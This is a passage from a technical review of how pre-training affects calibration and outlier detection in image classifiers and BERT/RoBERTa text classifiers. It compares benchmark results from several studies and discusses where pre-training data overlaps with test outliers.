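| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8% → 73.9% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.0 → 2.9 |

Pre-training at least halved both measures of calibration error on every dataset. Its effect on detection of unfamiliar inputs varied much more, from 2 points on Tiny ImageNet to almost 14 on CIFAR-100.

### Noise and photographs

The eight sets of outliers include photographs, two kinds of random pixels, and computer-generated blobs. The results for the individual sets show a different pattern from the averages. In the last row, the outliers are CIFAR-100 pictures for the CIFAR-10 networks, CIFAR-10 pictures for the CIFAR-100 networks, and pictures from ImageNet classes outside the standard 1,000 for the Tiny ImageNet networks.

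| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.2% → 96.7% | 48.8% → 96.5% | 49.4% → 67.4% |
| Rademacher (two-valued) noise | 97.5% → 97.6% | 52.3% → 98.8% | 70.7% → 75.0% |
| Blobs | 94.7% → 97.2% | 85.9% → 89.6% | 76.2% → 69.5% |
| Textures | 88.3% → 93.7% | 73.5% → 79.7% | 68.7% → 72.4% |
| House numbers | 91.8% → 95.7% | 74.5% → 79.6% | 86.6% → 89.1% |
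| Places scenes | 87.4% → 91.0% | 74.1% → 74.6% | 76.8% → 74.6% |
| LSUN scenes | 88.7% → 93.7% | 70.5% → 70.9% | 73.2% → 71.6% |
| Other objects | 87.1% → 90.7% | 75.5% → 75.3% | 72.7% → 71.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of noise account for 86% of the gain from pre-training. Without them, pre-training raises the average AUROC from 75.7% to 78.3%. It makes almost no difference for scenes or for CIFAR-10 pictures, which look the most like the training images.

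The gain on noise was large because the CIFAR-100 networks trained from scratch did no better than chance at detecting it. The CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch detected the same noise with an AUROC above 96%, so it isn't hard to detect in general. If Li and Hoiem are right that training does little to control confidence on such unfamiliar inputs, changing the dataset or starting point can change that confidence a lot. Detecting noise is useful if a camera breaks, but it's weak evidence that a network will recognise an unfamiliar object.

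The CIFAR-10 result is more convincing. Detection improved on all eight sets, and by 3.6 to 5.4 points on each of the five sets of photographs.

### The small gain on Tiny ImageNet

Gaussian noise explains the whole gain on Tiny ImageNet. Over the other seven sets, the average AUROC slipped from 75.0% to 74.8%.

One likely reason is that Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues removed its 200 classes from the pre-training data, so the networks saw 800 other classes but no extra pictures of the classes they had to learn. They did not remove related classes for the CIFAR networks, although by their count ImageNet has 153 classes related to CIFAR-10, many of them dog breeds. Some of the gain on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from extra pictures of the kinds of objects it contains.

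The pre-training pictures may also have added less variety for the network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Those classes already cover varied objects from the same source, whereas the CIFAR networks were otherwise trained only on small pictures from a different collection. MSP may have limited what better features could achieve. In Huang and Li's experiment, the features came from all of ImageNet, yet MSP still got much worse as the number of classes grew. This limit might also explain why pre-training helped with photographs on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all with scenes on CIFAR-100.

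A detection test on CIFAR-10 networks pre-trained without the 153 related classes would help to separate these explanations. Hendrycks and colleagues did train such networks, but they used them to measure other abilities:

- On images altered to fool the network, accuracy was 1.04 points lower than with full pre-training.
- With wrong labels in the training data, the average error over a range of noise levels was 14.5%, compared with 15.9% for full pre-training.
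- With very uneven numbers of images per class, the error rose by 2.1 points. Full pre-training had beaten SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of rare classes, by 12.6 points.

So the related classes contributed little to robustness or to handling class imbalance. The same could be true of calibration and detection, but these tests didn't measure either.

With pre-training, the RMS calibration error on Tiny ImageNet fell by half, even though the pre-training data contained none of the dataset's 200 classes. This is some direct evidence that calibration can improve without extra pictures of the same classes.

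### Short fine-tuning as an explanation for better calibration

Better calibration may come less from ImageNet than from the short fine-tuning. Fine-tuning took 10 passes through the CIFAR sets and 20 through Tiny ImageNet, compared with 100 for training from scratch. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, was also only 0.001, whereas it started at 0.1 for networks trained from scratch in the paper's other experiments.

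This could matter because, according to Guo and colleagues, networks become overconfident when they keep training on examples they already get right. Ten passes in small steps give a network less opportunity to do this than 100 passes in large ones. However, only the networks trained from scratch used dropout, which usually reduces overfitting.

The experiment compares two complete ways of building a classifier, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from broader data. Two further runs would have helped show this: a pre-trained network fine-tuned for 100 passes, and a network trained from scratch but stopped early. The comparison is still useful to a developer choosing between the two methods, because a network without pre-training would probably be inaccurate after ten short passes.

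The comparison would also be more informative after temperature scaling. On Tiny ImageNet, scaling reduced the RMS error of the pre-trained networks from 4.15 to 3.55 points, so the two methods can work together. But Guo and colleagues' deep CIFAR-100 network had an average error of 1.26 points after temperature scaling alone, compared with 2.5 points after pre-training. This comparison is rough because the networks and bins differed, but it suggests that temperature scaling, which fits a single number, could have corrected much of the miscalibration that pre-training removed.

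### Pre-training on scenes

Hendrycks and colleagues also pre-trained a network on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, its RMS calibration error was 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 after ImageNet pre-training and 6.4 without pre-training. Pre-training on scenes thus improved calibration almost as much as pre-training on objects, even though CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles.

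This is further evidence that the pre-training data needn't contain the classes of the final task. It doesn't show that variety produced the results, because both collections are large as well as varied, and short fine-tuning could also explain both results. A better test would compare ImageNet with an equally large but narrow collection, such as a million tissue slides.

With wrong labels in the CIFAR-100 training data, the average error was 55.4% without pre-training, 49.5% after pre-training on Places365 and 39.1% after pre-training on ImageNet. Places365 reduced the error only about a third as much as ImageNet did. The choice of collection might therefore matter more for calibration on CIFAR-100 than it did on CIFAR-10.

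### Pre-training on the target dataset itself

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) separates the effect of extra data from the effect of an extra round of training. It compares 50-layer classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 after no pre-training, pre-training on CIFAR-100 itself, or pre-training on ImageNet.

Their classifiers have a special final part that estimates uncertainty from one run of the network. They tested two designs. NatPN estimates how common an input's features are among the training examples and turns the result into an amount of evidence $n$. It then averages the network's prediction $\hat p$ with a default prediction $p_0$:

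$$p = \frac{n_0\,p_0 + n\,\hat{p}}{n_0 + n}$$

Here $n_0$ is the weight of the default. Suppose there are two classes, the default is 50% for each, $n_0$ is 10, and the network predicts 99% for the first class. The final probability is 98.5% if the evidence is 990, but 54.5% if the evidence is 1. An input with unusual features should have low evidence and therefore get a prediction close to the default, and low evidence can also serve as an outlier score.

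The second design, DUE, uses a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on how similar an input's features are to a set of learned reference points. Its outlier score is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes. The table shows averages over five runs, and AUROC is also averaged over five sets of outliers.

| Pre-training data | NatPN accuracy | NatPN AUROC | DUE accuracy | DUE AUROC |
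|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.45% | 85.81% | 72.41% | 80.04% |
| A tenth of CIFAR-100 | 67.25% | 78.50% | 63.86% | 72.44% |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 76.31% | 76.91% | 76.38% | 81.71% |
| ImageNet | 84.22% | 89.08% | 82.42% | 90.24% |

Pre-training on all of CIFAR-100 made detection worse for NatPN and improved it by less than 2 points for DUE. Pre-training on ImageNet improved it by 3 points for NatPN and 10 for DUE. An extra round of training therefore can't explain the gains, so the extra data must have contributed. This is better evidence for pre-training than the 2019 comparison, though for NatPN the gain isn't much larger than the variation between runs.

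Charpentier and colleagues attribute the gains to the quantity and quality of the data, both of which mattered for DUE. Using all of CIFAR-100 instead of a tenth of it raised DUE's AUROC by 9 points without adding any classes. Adding strong noise to the pre-training images lowered it from 81.71% to 74.89%. ImageNet is about 26 times as large as CIFAR-100 and more varied, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of its advantage comes from variety.

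The study also reports better calibration after ImageNet pre-training, but it uses the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from giving 100% to the correct class. This score improves with accuracy even if calibration stays the same. For example, suppose two classifiers each choose between two classes and are perfectly calibrated, but one is always 80% confident and the other always 90%. In its usual squared form, the Brier score is 0.32 for the first and 0.18 for the second. ImageNet pre-training raised accuracy by 6 points for NatPN and 10 for DUE, so the Brier score would be expected to improve even without better calibration.

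Other choices had effects of similar size. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised NatPN's AUROC from 81.79% to 89.08%. Using separate learning rates for the main network and the final part also improved detection for both designs.

### One dataset, 56 training recipes

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026) shows how much detection can vary between classifiers with the same training data and type of network. It tested 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The eight sets of outliers ranged from objects similar to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

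The table compares some of the recipes, with ordinary training in the first row. Adversarial training uses images altered slightly to fool the network. AugMix combines several altered versions of one picture. MixUp blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and mixes the labels to match. Supervised contrastive training works like the method Yang and colleagues used for their network trained from scratch.

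| Recipe | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 3.5 | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training, strong | 63.9% | 8.9 | 80.3% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 1.9 | 89.7% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 20.4 | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8 | 79.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4% | 6.5 | 79.0% |

AugMix and MixUp gave almost the same accuracy, but MixUp's calibration error was more than ten times as high and its AUROC was 5.6 points lower. Both make the training pictures more varied, so the difference may come from the labels. When MixUp blends a cat and a truck half-and-half, it trains the network to be 50% confident in each, which probably leaves it underconfident on ordinary pictures, much as wrong labels did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp and CutMix also narrow the range of the highest logits, so the logits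 of known images and outliers overlap more.

The 2019 pre-training experiments changed the training recipe and the data together. Results from the 56 networks show that the recipe alone can change AUROC by several points and calibration error by much more. None of these networks reproduces the particular differences in the 2019 study, so we can't use them to estimate how much of its gain came from the recipe. In one group, pre-trained on the same images with a contrastive method called MoCo v3, going from 100 to 1,000 passes lowered calibration error from 3.8 to 2.3 points and raised AUROC from 84.1% to 85.6%.

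#### Accuracy and detection

Across the 56 networks, average detection performance first rose and then fell as accuracy increased. The turning point was near 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it, so the decline is slight on average. Most networks in the lower range had adversarial training, so the rise may partly reflect how strongly the researchers altered the training images.

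This qualifies the earlier finding by Roady and colleagues that accurate networks tend to be better at detecting outliers. A developer can't assume that a more accurate network will detect outliers better, especially if the added accuracy comes from methods like CutMix.

Accuracy still has a direct effect on scores such as MSP, and a simple formula shows its size. If $a$ is the network's accuracy, then

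$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms compare outliers with the known images that the network classifies correctly and incorrectly. For MSP, these were 90.72% and 67.70% on average. With these values, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% increases the overall AUROC from 81.5% to 86.1%, even if the network treats outliers exactly as before.

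The formula gives a rough idea of how much accuracy could have contributed to the pre-training results. If DUE's score behaves like MSP, a 10-point gain in accuracy would account for only about 2 of the 10 points gained in AUROC. In the 2019 CIFAR-100 experiment, an accuracy gain of about 10 points would be enough to explain the whole average gain of 2.4 points on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues don't list accuracy alongside their detection results, so we can't check whether it rose that much.

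Some detectors depend much less on the classifier's accuracy. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 89.13% against correctly classified images and 83.96% against misclassified ones. GRAM, which uses correlations between features at many layers of the network, had almost identical AUROCs of 89.67% and 89.66%.

#### Detectors that suit one recipe

The best detector also changed with the recipe. The type of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of recipe and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either the recipe or the detector did separately.

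SCALE, which rescales a network's features before computing a score, had the best average rank. But both SCALE and ReAct performed at or near their best on the original ResNet-50 and clearly worse on the more accurate networks trained with newer recipes. Krumpl and colleagues think researchers had in effect designed these methods around one standard recipe. GRAM lost only 1.74 points on average between the original network and the others.

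The result of comparing pre-trained networks with networks trained from scratch can therefore depend on the detector. The 2019 study used only MSP, and the benefit from pre-training might have been larger or absent with another detector.

### Detectors for pre-trained networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 detection scores on a 13-layer network trained from scratch and on a pre-trained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained the first network and fine-tuned the second on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with either its usual 100 classes or 20 broader ones) and Tiny ImageNet. To measure detection, they compared outliers only with known images that the network classified correctly, which removes the direct effect of accuracy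 described above.

They sorted the outlier sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's features. For the network trained from scratch, the energy score and the highest logit worked best on near outliers, while scores that use the geometry of the features worked best on more distant ones. This pattern held for three ways of training the network.

Different detectors worked best for the pre-trained transformers. No single family of scores was best for near outliers. For the middle group, the best score on three of the four datasets was based on the error in reconstructing an image's features from the main patterns in the training features, where a large error suggests an outlier. For far outliers, the leading scores included ViM and others that measure the part of the features outside those patterns.

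The transformers' features also showed much less neural collapse than those of the network trained from scratch. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the mismatch between each class's average features and the classifier's weights for that class. A small mismatch is one sign of neural collapse. It was 0.03 to 0.13 for the network trained from scratch and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. The researchers suggest that some structure from pre-training survives fine-tuning. If so, reconstruction scores may work well because they use that structure, which the single-domain classifiers in the previous section had partly lost.

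However, the two networks differ in architecture as well as pre-training, so the transformers might have collapsed less even without pre-training. The study ranks detectors for each network and wasn't designed to measure how much pre-training improves detection. For both networks, scores based on class probabilities were best at finding the classifier's own mistakes. A developer who fine-tunes a pre-trained transformer may therefore need one score to decide which answers to trust and another to spot unfamiliar inputs.

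Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use measures of collapse alone, without example outliers, to predict which detectors would suit a network. Predictions learned from the 13-layer network worked well for an 18-layer ResNet, also trained on the small datasets. For ImageNet classifiers and fine-tuned transformers, the predictions did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length. Developers using a pre-trained network therefore still have to test detectors on outliers like those they expect in use.

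## Outliers that were already in the pre-training data

Some pre-training datasets contain hundreds of millions of images from the web, so many of the outliers that a fine-tuned classifier receives will resemble something from its pre-training. This overlap can make a detector look better than it is, as in the first version of OpenOOD. It can also make a detector look worse than it is, if the outliers are so familiar that the detector accepts them.

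### Out of scope and never seen

An input is out of scope if it belongs to none of the task's classes. It is unseen if nothing like it was in the training data, including the pre-training data. Suppose a developer takes a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tunes it to recognise ten dishes. A photograph of a terrier is out of scope but not unseen, because the pre-training data contained thousands of terriers. The missing breeds in Li and Hoiem's experiments were in scope but absent from the training data.

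A deployed system needs to flag the terrier whether or not the pre-training data included terriers, because none of its ten answers can be right. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses the same criterion, counting an image as an outlier if it contains no object from the task's classes.

It still matters whether test outliers resemble the pre-training data. Results from outliers that all resemble it may not carry over to objects that are new to the network. But a test that excludes familiar objects leaves out inputs that users will certainly submit.

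### Familiar outliers with and without labels

In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied familiar outliers, which they define as outliers that resemble the pre-training data in both appearance and the objects shown. These outliers need not be images used in pre-training. Miyai and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet's validation and test images, leaving out classes that overlapped with the task.

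All the networks in their main comparison were trained on the standard ImageNet images, but only some used the labels. The others were self-supervised, meaning they learned from the images alone, for example by giving similar features to different crops of one picture. The researchers then used linear probing, which trains a new last layer on the task and freezes the rest of the network. The only other light tuning method they tested was a variant with three new layers.

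The table shows the AUROC of MSP. The known images come from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the outliers are either familiar ImageNet objects or images from the other CIFAR set.

| Network and pre-training | CIFAR-10: ImageNet objects | CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 pictures | CIFAR-100: ImageNet objects | CIFAR-100: CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 95.8% | 88.3% | 80.0% | 73.9% |
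| ResNet-50, BYOL | 86.0% | 86.6% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 81.1% | 85.0% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 69.4% | 84.8% | 49.2% | 69.2% |
| Small transformer, with labels | 98.2% | 90.7% | 89.5% | 75.7% |
| Small transformer, iBOT | 80.7% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 74.4% |
| Small transformer, DINO | 80.0% | 86.1% | 56.6% | 73.3% |

The networks pre-trained with labels led by 7 to 34 points on ImageNet objects, but by less than 5 on the CIFAR outliers. Accuracy can't explain the gap, since BYOL, SwAV and iBOT gave slightly more accurate classifiers than pre-training with labels did.

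The CIFAR outliers are small pictures enlarged to fit the network, so they differ from the ImageNet objects in sharpness as well as familiarity. Miyai and colleagues therefore added sharp photographs from iNaturalist and SUN that show nothing from ImageNet's classes. With CIFAR-10 as the task, the ResNet-50 pre-trained with labels had an AUROC of 87.3% and 89.9% on these two sets, lower than its 95.8% on ImageNet objects. SwAV had 87.5% and 88.7%, higher than its 81.1% on ImageNet objects. MoCo v2 also did better on the new sets, while BYOL's results were mixed. Every network received the same photographs, so the pictures alone can't explain why the results changed in opposite directions. Familiar classes seem to have been easier to detect as outliers than unfamiliar ones after pre-training with labels, and harder after SwAV or MoCo v2.

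Miyai and colleagues suggest that training with labels pulls the features of each class together. Terrier images then form a compact cluster, which is unlikely to lie where the new last layer gives high confidence for a CIFAR class. Self-supervised training doesn't group images by class, so the terriers are scattered, and some land in those high-confidence regions. The paper illustrates this with a drawing but doesn't measure how compact the clusters are. The supervised networks also had a different training recipe, which included blended images. Blending probably doesn't explain their lead, since two blending methods, MixUp and CutMix, lowered MSP's AUROC in Krumpl and colleagues' tests.

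Detection also depends on whether the network is frozen. MoCo v2's AUROC on ImageNet objects rose from 69.4% with a frozen network to 93.0% when the researchers fine-tuned every layer on CIFAR-10, only 4 points behind pre-training with labels. They suggest that full fine-tuning erases what the network learned about the outliers. It also changes the features of the known classes, which could improve detection by itself.

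### Scores that read the features directly

Switching to another score that relies on the new last layer didn't reliably help. For MoCo v2 with CIFAR-100 as the task, the energy score had an AUROC of 34.9% on ImageNet objects, well below chance. The paper's remedy bypasses that layer and uses nearest-neighbour distance in the frozen pre-trained features. With either CIFAR dataset as the task, this raised AUROC on ImageNet objects to at least 99.9% for every network.

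Differences in sharpness probably contributed to these near-perfect results, because the known pictures were enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels and the outliers were not. A comparison with Caltech-101, a set of ordinary object photographs, avoids most of this problem. In that comparison, using nearest-neighbour distance raised MoCo v2's score from 85.4% to 96.4%, but the score for pre-training with labels rose only from 97.5% to 97.9%.

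However, nearest-neighbour distance did worse than MSP for all four ResNet-50 networks when the known images came from CIFAR-10 and the outliers from CIFAR-100. ViM, which combines features and logits, did well on both kinds of outlier, with an AUROC of about 90% on CIFAR-100 images and 100% on ImageNet objects. It had the best average of the 12 scores.

CLIP showed the same weakness. After linear probing on CIFAR-100, MSP detected ImageNet objects with an AUROC of 68.0%, compared with 93.4% for a transformer of the same design pre-trained with ImageNet labels. Nearest-neighbour distance in CLIP's features reached 99.97%, so the features contained the information needed to reject these outliers, though sharpness may again have made the task easier.

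### The warning about ImageNet-O

For labelled pre-training data, the opposite concern is more serious. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-O from ImageNet-22K, the full collection from which the standard 1,000 classes come. (Many papers call it ImageNet-21K.) They built the test in three steps:

1. They deleted the images of the 1,000 standard classes.
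2. They ran a ResNet-50 classifier on the rest and kept images that it assigned to a standard class with high confidence.
3. They selected 2,000 visually clear images by hand.

The known images in the test come from 200 of ImageNet's standard classes. ImageNet has a triceratops class, and ImageNet-O includes pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend training only on the 1,000 standard classes, because the test "becomes trivial if models train on ImageNet-22K". This is clearly true for a classifier that keeps all the classes, because it can label the *Tyrannosaurus* correctly, and a detector can flag any image whose most likely class lies outside the 1,000.

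Their own experiment gave a much less dramatic result. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned it on the standard classes. They measured detection with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector ranks outliers first. Guessing scores 16.67%, the share of outliers in the test. Pre-training raised MSP's score from 16.20% to 21.86%, and they discount even this gain because the two sets overlap. A vision transformer trained only on the standard classes reached 24.8%.

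This probably happened because fine-tuning replaced the output layer. The new layer had no class for *Tyrannosaurus*, so it again divided all its probability among the 1,000 standard classes. Some of the distinction may have survived in the features, but MSP uses only the final probabilities.

ImageNet-O also has a flaw that can penalise better classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 of its images and found an object from the standard classes in 20.2% of those they could judge. When a network confidently and correctly recognises such an object, the test counts that as a detection failure.

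### Outlier classes inside and outside ImageNet-21K

To avoid this flaw, Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO, a set of 5,879 outliers in 64 classes, and checked every image for objects from the standard classes. Nine of the outlier classes are also in ImageNet-21K and 55 are not, so researchers can use NINCO to test the effect of overlap directly.

Six of the network designs appear both with and without ImageNet-21K pre-training. The table shows the average FPR95 (the share of outliers accepted as known) across these six, first without pre-training and then with it.

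| Score | 55 classes not in ImageNet-21K | 9 classes in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.2% → 64.7% | 67.1% → 52.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.1% → 40.4% | 65.2% → 54.8% |

Pre-training improved detection both for classes that overlapped with the pre-training data and for classes that didn't, so overlap can't be the only source of the improvement. With MSP, the gain was almost twice as large for the overlapping classes, as one would expect if training on a labelled class helps a network reject that class later, but with Mahalanobis distance the gain was larger for the other classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the groups overall, and they warn that the groups differ in size and difficulty. Nine classes are also too few to establish whether overlap contributes to the gain.

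Their results for Galápagos fur seals show that a model can fail to flag outliers from a class it saw in pre-training. A vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on the standard classes accepted 98% of the fur seals as known when scored by Mahalanobis distance. Fur seals are easy to confuse with sea lions, which are a standard class, but a transformer that kept ImageNet-21K's own classes labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

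A detector can fail in this way because fine-tuning has removed the distinction or because the score gives it too little weight. Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes in four ImageNet classifiers. They trained a linear classifier on features from both known images and outliers, and treated its remaining errors as a sign of missing information. They also used the outliers to choose the most useful feature directions for Mahalanobis distance, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the two transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier. But the best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what outliers to expect can't choose the directions in advance.

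### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported a large gain from pre-training. They fine-tuned all layers of a vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, to classify CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 96%, compared with a previous best of about 85%.

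The pre-training data overlapped extensively with the outliers. Even the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes include 153 related to CIFAR-10, according to the count in the 2019 pre-training study. The outliers were outside the CIFAR-100 classifier's classes, but the network had learned from labelled pictures of similar objects. Miyai and colleagues don't count CIFAR pictures as familiar, because they look so different from ImageNet's sharper photographs. By their definition, this experiment hardly tests familiar outliers.

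Several of the results suggest that overlap was not enough by itself. The table shows networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, 50 layers | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT, 101 layers | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
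| Vision transformer, pre-trained without labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

The BiT networks and the first two transformers had the same pre-training data, and so the same overlap with the outliers, yet their AUROCs with Mahalanobis distance ranged from 81.7% to 95.5%. The smaller BiT network scored below the earlier record.

The last two rows compare pre-training with and without labels at nearly equal accuracy. The network pre-trained with labels did better by about 4 points with Mahalanobis distance and 8 with MSP, which fits the pattern in the linear-probing experiments. The paper describes both networks as pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. But Miyai and colleagues note that few self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet-21K were public, so the network pre-trained without labels may have used the 1,000-class set instead. In that case, the comparison mixes the effect of labels with the effect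 of more data.

The choice of score also mattered. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the CIFAR-100 classes and used its confidence to detect CIFAR-10 pictures, with an AUROC of 69.5%. When they added the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the probability CLIP assigned to them as the score, AUROC rose to 94.7%, although CLIP's features were the same. The second result shows that the features contain the information needed to separate the two datasets, but it doesn't show how well a detector would work in use, because developers can rarely list every outlier class.

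An experiment on bacterial DNA avoided this kind of overlap. Fort and colleagues trained a classifier on ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 groups discovered after 2016. They had pre-trained it on unlabelled sequences from the ten known groups and from 60 others discovered in between, but none from the test outliers. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier network without pre-training. The two networks differed in architecture, so pre-training may not explain the whole gain, but the gain can't come from pre-training on the test groups.

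It is unknown how much of the 11-point gain on CIFAR came from overlap. Finding out would require pre-training the same transformer again on the same number of images, but without the classes related to CIFAR-10.

### Overlap in newer tests

Removing overlap is harder for networks trained on web images, because nobody has fully catalogued those images. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls the problem "OOD information leakage". It argues that tests built from common objects inevitably overlap with CLIP's pre-training data, and recommends testing on specialised images such as pathology slides and satellite pictures.

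*ICONIC-444* (2026) follows a similar idea with 3.1 million industrial images. Three CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised methods on its Almond task, and the paper attributes this to poor coverage of such images in pre-training. But CLIP also classified images from the known classes poorly, so its weak detection may come as much from its unfamiliarity with those classes as from its unfamiliarity with the outliers.

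Even a very large dataset can cover some categories poorly. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), CLIP and DINOv2 detected outliers far better than networks pre-trained on ImageNet when 1,000 random classes were known and another 1,000 served as outliers. DINOv2 still did badly on certain categories, possibly because they were rare in its pre-training data. An average over many classes can hide such failures, so developers should also check the results for each outlier class.

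Overlap with the task's own training data causes a different error. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that used memos as outliers, although the classifier had been trained on memos and the detector's reference set included them. The detector correctly treated the memos as familiar, but the test counted this as failure, so AUROC was 32.6%. Removing the memo class and retraining the network raised AUROC to 91.1%.

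Balachandran proposes a check for this mistake. It flags an outlier class that a classifier trained with labels can separate almost perfectly from the known classes, but that ordinary detectors largely miss. In controlled tests, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Among 24 standard pairs of known and outlier sets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of the pair rather than a leak. The networks in the controlled tests had all been pre-trained on ImageNet, and the check wasn't designed to find overlap with that data. A benchmark can therefore pass the check and still consist largely of objects the network saw in pre-training.

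## Text classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa

Developers can build text classifiers on BERT or RoBERTa, two transformers that share most of their design and were pre-trained to predict words hidden from ordinary passages. Google trained BERT in 2018 on books and English Wikipedia. A year later, researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington trained RoBERTa on about ten times as much text, adding news articles, web pages and stories.

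If classifiers built on RoBERTa are better calibrated or better at spotting outliers than those built on BERT, RoBERTa's more varied training text is one possible reason. But RoBERTa was also trained for longer, on more text, and with a different method, which included hiding different words each time a passage came up. A difference between the two therefore can't be attributed to variety alone.

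### Calibration on three pairs of datasets

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned both networks on three tasks. They tested each classifier on more text from its training dataset and on a second dataset for the same task:

- Inference. The classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training uses SNLI, and the second dataset is MNLI, which covers several genres.
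- Paraphrase. The classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same. Training uses questions from the website Quora (QQP), and the second dataset consists of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- Common sense. The classifier picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a passage. Training uses SWAG, and the second dataset is HellaSWAG, a harder set designed to exploit the weaknesses of pre-trained networks.

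The second dataset is a covariate shift in each case, so these tests measure calibration on unfamiliar text but not outlier detection. The table shows averages over five fine-tuning runs. It gives calibration errors in points, before and after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted only on the training dataset.

| Test data | BERT accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy | BERT calibration error | RoBERTa calibration error |
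|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.0% | 91.2% | 2.54 → 1.14 | 1.93 → 0.84 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 73.5% | 78.8% | 7.03 → 3.61 | 3.62 → 1.46 |
| QQP | 90.3% | 91.1% | 2.71 → 0.97 | 2.33 → 0.88 |
| TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 87.6% | 86.7% | 8.51 → 7.15 | 9.55 → 7.86 |
| SWAG | 79.4% | 82.5% | 2.49 → 0.85 | 1.76 → 0.76 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 34.5% | 41.7% | 12.62 → 12.83 | 11.93 → 11.22 |

On familiar text, RoBERTa's calibration error was 0.4 to 0.7 points lower than BERT's, and temperature scaling reduced the difference to 0.3 points or less. The small initial advantage is uncertain. Desai and Durrett measured these errors on half of each dataset's development data, and on the other half of SWAG, BERT had the lower error, at 2.51 points compared with 3.02 for RoBERTa.

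On unfamiliar text, RoBERTa had about half of BERT's calibration error on MNLI but a slightly higher error on tweets. The HellaSWAG results are hard to interpret because the two halves of the dataset probably contain different kinds of question. BERT's calibration error was 12.62 points on one half and 2.24 on the other, and RoBERTa's accuracy was 42% on the first half and 59% on the second. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) summarizes the study as showing that RoBERTa is better calibrated than BERT, but the results are more mixed than that.

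RoBERTa's better calibration on MNLI seems to come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, average confidence on MNLI was 80.6% for BERT and 82.4% for RoBERTa. On tweets it was about 96% for both, but RoBERTa was less accurate and worse calibrated. The MNLI result resembles Zhao and colleagues' example in which better coverage improved calibration only by raising accuracy.

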